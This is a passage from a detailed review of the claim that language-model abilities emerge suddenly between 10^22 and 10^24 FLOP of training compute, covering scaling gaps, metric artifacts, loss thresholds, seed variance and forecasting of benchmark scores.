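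Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model examples that include intermediate steps, which leads it to write out its own steps before answering. On maths word problems, this did no better than asking LaMDA for the answer directly until the model had 68 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The emergent result is the advantage of one prompting method over another, rather than the ability to solve the problems. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022), a blog post about the survey, reports that chain-of-thought prompting reached 57% on a set of school maths problems at 10^24 FLOP. That figure is the training compute of the model that got the result, not the compute at which the method started to help.

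The lowest figure in the table, 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, comes from a related technique. Researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models, or trained them further, to write out their working for 8-digit addition on a "scratchpad". This began to help at 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as much compute to add four- or five-digit numbers without a scratchpad. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3 had no special training in addition and the lower figure marks where the scratchpad started to help, not where the sums became reliable. But it suggests that the compute at which an arithmetic skill appears depends heavily on how people train and prompt the model.

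### The gaps between model sizes

The survey's charts have few points between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, but none between 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10^22 FLOP) and 175 billion (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), which took more than 13 times as much compute. DeepMind's Gopher family has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of almost 40 times in compute. LaMDA has none between 8 billion and 68 billion, a gap of about 18 times in compute.

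Suppose OpenAI had trained a GPT-3 with 48 billion parameters, about halfway across the gap on a logarithmic scale. If accuracy on three-digit addition climbed steadily from 8% to 80%, that model would get about 44% of the sums right. If accuracy jumped all at once, the model would get either 8% or 80% right, depending on where the jump came. The published results are consistent with all three outcomes. They show that GPT-3 improves far more across the gap than over the several orders of magnitude before it, but they cannot show how abruptly it improves.

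The problem is worse for Gopher. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 1.3 × 10^22 and 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, so the rise on MMLU could have happened anywhere in that interval, which covers about four-fifths of the claimed range on a logarithmic scale. For Gopher, the range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP therefore reflects little more than the gap in compute between two models.

Some onsets are easier to locate. The next GPT-3 model below the 13-billion-parameter one has 6.7 billion parameters, so the first sign of three-digit addition appears within a twofold increase in size. Ganguli and colleagues also report that Google's program-writing models solved 6% of a set of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. Success had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Of their three examples, this is the best evidence that a gain can be quick, but it is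 also the smallest gain, since success only about doubled as the model doubled in size.

A good theory could make up for the missing models by predicting where a threshold should be. Wei and colleagues found few convincing explanations. They suggest that a problem with many sequential steps may need a model with a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps, and that a model may need enough parameters to store the answers to questions about the world. Both ideas concern model size, and developers can use the same compute to train a large model or a small one, so the ideas would not give a fixed threshold in FLOP even if they are right.

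### Why the rows cluster there

The upper end of the range reflects the models available in 2022. The largest in the survey was PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If an ability needed more compute than that, language models would have seemed to lack it.

The one row above 10^24 FLOP, for the Word in Context benchmark, shows how easily this can mislead people. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-3's design might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance once Google scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. Without the larger PaLM, the survey would have had no row for this benchmark. Wei and colleagues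 list dozens of other tasks, including chess and hard mathematics, on which both GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance.

Later models provide some data above 10^24 FLOP. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain's analysis for Epoch AI, covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most models below 10^24 FLOP do little better than random guessing on it, and some do worse because they misinterpret the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On this harder test, scores start to rise roughly where the claimed range ends. If Gopher's gain of about 30 points on MMLU was spread evenly across the compute gap in its family, it works out to 19 points per tenfold increase, close to the 17 that Denain finds on a set of difficult maths problems.

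The lower end of the range depends partly on which tests researchers chose. Four of the survey's eight charts of few-shot tasks use BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. Its organisers asked for tasks that they believed were beyond the language models of the time, so a task that a model trained with 10^20 FLOP could already do was unlikely to qualify. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, researchers selected questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. GPT-3 shows no emergence on it at any size, whereas the largest Gopher model, trained with about 60% more compute than the largest GPT-3, scores more than 20 percentage points above chance.

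The survey also has a selection effect. Wei and colleagues looked specifically for cases of emergence, so their table cannot show how common emergence is or whether abilities in general improve suddenly. They mention several tasks on which large models set records after improving smoothly with scale, including a well-known set of trivia questions. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), the BIG-Bench paper, covers a broader sample of tasks and reports both patterns. Performance usually improved gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory. Sudden gains were more common on tasks with several steps, or with scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

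The essay *understanding emergence in large language models*, on the forum LessWrong, discusses a BIG-Bench task in which models name a film from a string of emoji. It describes an apparent jump in performance between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, then questions whether the jump is real. For models trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, those sizes correspond to about 2 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The essay adds only limited support for the range, because it shares much of its evidence with the other two works. Wei and colleagues took many of their cases from BIG-Bench, and their table also includes two of the three examples in Ganguli's paper, GPT-3 on addition and Gopher on MMLU. The three works mostly describe the same few model families.

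### The same ability with less compute

Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability" and can fall with better data, model designs or training methods.

Wei and colleagues' best example compares PaLM with older models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better. More compute cannot explain PaLM's advantage, because PaLM was trained with slightly less than GPT-3 (2.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 3.1 × 10^23). Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from training data with more code and more languages, and from splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these explanations one at a time, because that would take too many expensive training runs.

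The threshold for instruction following fell within months, as other researchers got comparable results from much smaller models. Google researchers first fine-tuned LaMDA models on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions and tested them on unfamiliar tasks. The fine-tuning hurt models at 7 × 10^21 FLOP (8 billion parameters) or below, and helped at about 10^23 FLOP. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with human feedback, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models. The figure of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in the survey's table is therefore the compute used in the first successful attempt.

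### From a table to a range

Wei and colleagues give separate figures for different abilities, so "10^22 to 10^24 FLOP" is best treated as a reading of their table rather than a result they reported. Google Research came closest to stating the range in its blog post, where it wrote that models do better than chance only above 10^22 FLOP on arithmetic and MMLU-style questions, and only above 10^24 FLOP on Word in Context.

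Google gave two thresholds for different tasks, and the upper one is based on Word in Context alone. The popular claim changes their meaning by making them the two ends of a single range in which performance in general rises sharply. The blog post also made emergence sound more exact than the survey had, by defining it as a surge "at a specific scale threshold".

The blog post and the survey's table also differ on MMLU. The table says the ability emerges at 3.1 to 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while the post says above 10^22. Both describe the same results, but the post gives the compute used by the largest models that failed, and the table gives the compute used by the smallest models that succeeded. The same thing may have happened with chain-of-thought prompting. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a shorter article by Wei and Bommasani, who also worked on the survey, puts the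 critical size for it at 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the table's figure. That is close to the 7 × 10^21 FLOP used by the LaMDA model one size below the successful one.

Later papers repeat the finding. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, says the survey's charts show a rapid onset of ability at about 10^22 FLOP. *How Small Can 6G Reason* (2026), a paper on small language models for mobile networks, describes near-random scores below about 10^22 FLOP and sharp gains around 10^23. It also says 10^22 FLOP corresponds to models of roughly 10 to 13 billion parameters. This was about right for GPT-3 models of that size, but Llama 3.2 1B was trained with several times 10^22 FLOP and has about a tenth of the parameters.

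The claim also appears in writing about AI policy, sometimes stated more carefully. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at 2 × 10^22 FLOP to illustrate how larger models can gain unexpected abilities, and adds that other jumps came at different thresholds. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Ganguli and colleagues for the idea that a small increase in compute can bring a large improvement, but says in a footnote that most such thresholds are gradual.

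The claim may also have spread through EU documents, though they came too late to be its origin. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote an internal report for the European Commission's research centre, *General Purpose AI Models under the AI Act*, in 2024, two years after the survey and the blog post. In a note to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the editors describe that report as offering preliminary insights into compute and capabilities, and say it clearly showed the need for further scientific work. In one of the public studies that followed, Erben and colleagues conclude that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, which are what Wei's table lists.

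*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size or amount of compute. It then notes that other researchers attribute the suddenness to how the abilities were scored.

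## Are the sudden gains real, or produced by how tests are scored?

The best-known objection to emergent abilities is about the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with scale, and that a harsh metric can make this smooth rise look like a sudden jump. If they are right, scoring the same outputs with a gentler metric should make the jump disappear. They argue that some of the published jumps appear to be illusions, but don't claim that all of them are.

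### How a smooth gain becomes a cliff

Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the metric gives a point only when the whole answer matches, the model earns the point with probability *p*^10. A moderate improvement on each symbol, from *p* = 0.80 to *p* = 0.95, then raises the model's chance of earning the point from 11% to 60%.

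| Chance of getting each symbol right | Whole answer right, 5 symbols | Whole answer right, 10 symbols | Average number of wrong symbols out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 12% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |

The first column rises and the last column falls, both in equal steps. The ten-symbol score barely moves at first and then rises sharply.

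If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the chance *p* of getting that token right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all L tokens right is about e^(−Lℓ). So if ℓ falls as a smooth power law in training compute, as in scaling laws, the whole-answer score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The climb comes at higher compute for longer answers.

Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with *p* = 0.50 gets about one ten-symbol answer in a thousand right, so on a 100-question test it will score zero about nine times in ten. A reader of the chart would conclude that the model lacks the ability entirely. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute the apparent jumps partly to how few large models the charts include, which is the same problem that makes GPT-3's rise on arithmetic hard to locate.

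### Rescoring GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran their main experiment on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When only a perfect answer earned credit, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to get the right answer, the improvement was steady. They also tested the models on many more questions. On this larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance under the all-or-nothing metric, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with *p*^L.

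This is good evidence that the flat stretch in the arithmetic charts was partly an illusion. It is weaker evidence about the range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The two largest models in the experiment had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters and took about 1.2 × 10^22 and 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The experiment included no models between them. That gap is twice as wide as the one in the original charts, and no metric can show how performance changes within it.

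Much of the improvement also remains under a metric that gives partial credit. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit rose from 43% to 93%. This rise is smaller, but the model still went from getting most digits wrong to getting nearly all of them right.

For other model families, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under any sensible metric. An automatic search found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics: exact string match, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model puts its highest probability on the right option.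 This fits the objection that the scoring produces the jumps, but widely used metrics will account for more results of any kind, so the 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench scores that use those two metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some sudden gains may be coincidence. BIG-Bench has more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million), and a few will show a jump by chance.

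The BIG-Bench outputs of Google's LaMDA were public, so Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could rescore them. LaMDA's scores had jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice grade metric, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. In networks that classified handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters improved smoothly, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the networks got credit only for classifying several characters correctly.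 So a metric can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth. The evidence on whether this happened in language models comes from the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results.

### Two replies

Many users need the whole answer to be right, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the score of practical or political interest is often inherently all-or-nothing. Somebody who relies on a model for ten-symbol answers will notice the rise from 11% to 60% in correct answers, however gradual the gain per symbol. The objection is a good reason for forecasters to watch a smoother quantity, but the practical change can still be sudden.

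The other reply concerns multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the answer is one letter, so errors can't compound. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that gains on these tests look sudden because the score on each question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others. But MMLU averages the scores on about 14,000 questions, so the result rises suddenly only if many of them flip at about the same scale, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would. Snell and colleagues rescored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, by the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and performance still stayed flat and then rose sharply.

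### The probability on the wrong options

Schaeffer returned to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers five families of open models and a dozen benchmarks, and traces each question through the steps that turn a model's raw probabilities into a score.

Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. The scoring program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it checks whether the right option has the highest probability. At each step, the researchers measured how closely a single question's result tracked training compute across the models in a family.

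On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the raw probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% after the program discarded everything but the listed options. Converting the scores to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster needs to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with compute, as well as that of the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It is marked right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations, because moving probability from one wrong option to another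 changes the score only if one of them was close to being the model's top choice.

Switching to the Brier score, which had worked for LaMDA, does not solve this. In the example above, the even spread has a Brier score of 0.48 and the lopsided one 0.72, although the right answer has the same probability in both. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that the Brier score tracked compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did. This is a substantial change from the 2023 paper. A continuous metric can remove an apparent jump without making the result predictable. They also found that the probabilities on right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, which might allow someone to forecast each option separately. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

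### A threshold in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a smooth rise in the raw probability of the right answer can hide a real turning point. A model can raise the probability of all four options by learning what answers look like, without learning which one is right.

Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved during training. They trained another 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same text, the same way of splitting it into tokens and nearly the same design. The tests used 12 datasets, ranging from trivia to school mathematics.

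Models with the same pretraining loss scored equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

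Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model that puts all its probability on one random option averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by spreading the probability evenly, without knowing any answers. Some of the improvement in LaMDA's smooth Brier curves may be of this kind.

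This is the strongest evidence that some thresholds are real. The 28 smaller models each used at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and all of them stayed near chance on the four harder datasets. The three longer runs ended at 2.7 × 10^22, 1.1 × 10^23 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. With this recipe, MMLU and GSM8K scores began to rise at roughly the compute the popular claim suggests. Snell and colleagues report a similar result for OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, where the first model to beat chance on MMLU had used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

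But a threshold in loss doesn't correspond to a single number of FLOP, because the compute needed to reach a given loss depends on model size. The table shows how much training models of different sizes need to reach a loss of 2.2, calculated with the corrected Chinchilla formula. It is only an illustration, because the formula describes training on different text from Du's.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
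|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion | 110 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 |

Reaching the same threshold takes 40 times as much compute for the 1-billion-parameter model as for the 6-billion one. By the formula, no amount of training would be enough for a model below about 0.8 billion parameters, because the penalty for small size alone keeps the loss above 2.2. A rule that models gain this ability at 10^22 FLOP would overestimate the compute some models need and underestimate it for others.

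Better data also moves the threshold. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its training text. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both versions on the same set of web pages and found that the second began to beat chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

A model's loss depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, so a value such as 2.2 doesn't carry over to a model trained on different data. Measuring every model's loss on the same text only partly solves this. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that the choice of shared text can reverse which training data looks better for a given task. They also sorted the scaling curves for 46 tasks from an earlier study and found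 that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included sudden breakthroughs, but also scores that got worse with scale, went up and down, or had no trend.

### When the same training run succeeds or fails

Scaling charts usually plot one training run at each size. But the result of a run depends partly on chance, because a number called the seed determines the parameters' random starting values and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked what the charts would look like with many seeds.

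In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, training each model size 200 times with different random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the typical result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. The split appeared abruptly at two attention heads (the units a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens) or three layers. Below that, no run succeeded. The skill therefore required a minimum model size, but that size was well below the one at which most runs learned it.

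This could mislead someone who has only one run per size. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes. About four times out of five, the smallest model will fail and the largest will succeed, so a chart of single runs will show a clean switch from failure to success. Where the switch appears will depend on luck.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a strict metric, whole-answer accuracy, had caused the split into two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two groups.

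Training a large model 200 times would be too expensive, so the researchers used a shortcut for MMLU. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or above. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller model was also statistically significant in the loss (p < 0.001).

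Guessing gives 25%, and the copies near 0% had failed to produce a valid option at all. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether a model relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, and to a lesser extent whether it knew the subject. The same may be true of the original MMLU jump. That would explain why thousands of answers seem to change from wrong to right together, since a model that doesn't understand the format can't use what it knows on any of the questions.

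Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps inside models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved copies from each training run, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it sooner on average, though the timing varied by seed. The probability of the right token, a continuous quantity, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

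At the same moment, some attention heads switched from attending to all tokens about equally to attending to the ones that mattered. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy of the model from before the jump and forced 16 of its heads to use the later attention patterns. That recovered most of the missing performance. This is a real change in how the model works, not a product of the metric. It also happened below the claimed range of compute. Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest in the study used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the range's lower end.

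### What the dispute has settled

Both sides were partly right. A harsh metric can make smooth progress look sudden, and this explains much of the apparent jump in multi-digit arithmetic, but not every case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, lists sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal workings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, also counts the split between successful and failed runs as a discontinuity that remains when the metric is changed.

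*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes three kinds of jump: those created by a metric, those that depend on a model's finite size, and those that reflect the formation of a new mechanism. Researchers have not settled which kind each jump in Wei's table is. To find out, somebody would have to retrain GPT-3 or Gopher at several sizes between those already tested, with several random seeds for each size, and examine the models' internal workings. That would be expensive, and there is little commercial reason to do it for a training recipe from 2020.

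Whether sudden gains are real or produced by the scoring matters less than it might seem for the claim about 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, because neither kind appears at a fixed amount of training compute. That amount changes with the length of the answer and the scoring method if the metric produces the gain, and with the data, the model's size and the random seed if the gain is real.

### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

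If a jump is only a product of the metric, measuring small models more finely should make it possible to forecast. One method, PassUntil, lets a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds, so that a success rate of one in ten thousand can be distinguished from zero. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this makes a model's chance of solving a given problem predictable from smaller models. But Hu and colleagues note that task scores remain hard to extrapolate even with carefully built metrics.

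Snell and colleagues tried to forecast jumps using models that still scored at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the jump happen at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, and that more examples raise that loss further. They fine-tuned saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the loss at which each jump began, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

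| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is generous, because on the corrected Chinchilla curve, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its value at 10^22 FLOP takes about eight times the compute, which is more than the best lead in the table. Many of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1, but a regulator who wanted the answer in FLOP would still get a wide interval.

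Snell and colleagues also made a forecast about APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of its problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained the same way would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never built such a model, and nobody has checked the forecast. They compare their fourfold lead in training compute with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which applied to skills that smaller models already had to some degree.

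*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) instead tracks a model's internals during training. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Induction relies on an attention head that looks at the previous token. When that head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps, or 15% of training, in advance.

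Howe then built an artificial language in which the same head is useful for another purpose, and prevented ten models from learning induction. The warning sign still appeared in all ten. Testing for more parts of the mechanism removed the false alarms, but researchers could do this only because they already knew how induction works. They have no comparable explanation of how a large model passes an exam or writes a working program.

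## How well does training compute predict test scores?

Training compute predicts an average over many tasks better than it predicts any single task. David Owen measured the difference in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using MMLU and BIG-Bench results for 36 models of 11 designs. The models' training compute spanned five orders of magnitude.

Developers split compute differently between model size and training text. To adjust for this, Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the amount that a run with the best split would need to reach the same loss. Gopher's scaled compute, for example, would be about half the compute it used.

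Owen then fitted an S-curve to the average score on each benchmark, leaving out the largest models, and checked how well the curve predicted their results. For models trained with ten times more compute than those used in the fit, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. Gopher gained about 19 points on MMLU per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate an error of 6 points corresponds to a factor of two in compute.

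The method works only once scores have started to rise, because when all the models score no better than chance, their results give little indication of where improvement will begin. Scores on single tasks were also much harder to predict than averages. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice ones.

Owen forecast that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, the study's threshold for human level, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10^26. Models passed 80% with less compute than the central forecast. In December 2023, Google's Gemini technical report gave scores of 83.6% for Gemini Ultra and 83.1% for GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the suite. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so even the top of the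 interval is below Owen's central forecast. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months before Owen published. Some of the gap may come from prompting, since Google had the models write out their reasoning, which tends to raise scores on these tasks. Still, an error of about a factor of three is respectable for a forecast that extrapolated to more than ten times the compute of PaLM, the largest well-documented model of the time.

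Developers are better placed than outsiders to predict a large model's test scores, because they can train a series of small models with the same recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Meta did this. OpenAI fitted a power law to the success rates of small models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and predicted GPT-4's result from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It also noted that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems while the average improved smoothly. For Llama 3, Meta used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

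### Why the steep part moves

Scores follow an S-curve because the questions in a test differ in difficulty. A very weak model can only guess. As models improve, they begin to answer the easiest questions, and the score rises fastest when their ability reaches the difficulty of most of the questions. The score levels off when only the hardest questions are left, along with some that have wrong answer keys.

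Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a formula and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(s(a − d))

Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the test, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which produces the S shape. The score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The slope *s* is large if the questions are all about equally hard and small if they vary widely. Ho and colleagues gave the fitting program no information about compute, yet the abilities it found rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

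a = k ln C + b

The constant *b* stands for the quality of the training methods. Combining the two formulas, a model scores 50% when

C = e^((d − b)/k)

The S-curve is steepest at this amount of compute, which is higher for harder tests and falls over time as better methods raise *b*. In three families of Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 to a model's ability. If a test is 0.39 harder than another, the steepest part of its curve is therefore at ten times as much compute.

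The S-curve also implies that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed factor. For Gopher on MMLU, the factor was about five after subtracting lucky guesses. The table applies that factor to two hypothetical tests, one centred on 10^23 FLOP and the other on 10^25.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
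| 10^21 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 4% |
| 10^24 | 83% | 17% |
| 10^25 | 96% | 50% |
| 10^26 | 99% | 83% |
| 10^27 | 99.8% | 96% |

Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the score rises by 67 points on the easier test and by 16 on the harder one. Someone who saw only the easier test would conclude that models improve sharply in that range and hardly at all after 10^25.

MMLU behaves like the easier test and GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, more like the harder one. In the families that Wei and colleagues surveyed, MMLU scores were near chance at about 10^22 FLOP, and Chinchilla reached 67.6% with 5.8 × 10^23. Llama 2 70B used slightly more compute than Chinchilla and got 25% on GPQA Diamond, which is exactly what guessing would give. These are some of the results from Epoch AI:

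| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 8.0 × 10^23 | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

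Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by an average of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, but individual models can fall far from this trend. DeepSeek-V2 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, and the difference in scores is more than twice its statistical error. A forecast based on compute alone would have ranked GPT-4 higher.

Test scores can also rise very gradually with compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Holding developer and release period fixed, they found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by only 2.2. At that rate, raising a score from 10% to 90% would take more than 100,000 times the compute. Errors in the compute estimates probably flatten the fitted curve somewhat,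 but the curve shows no sign of a threshold.

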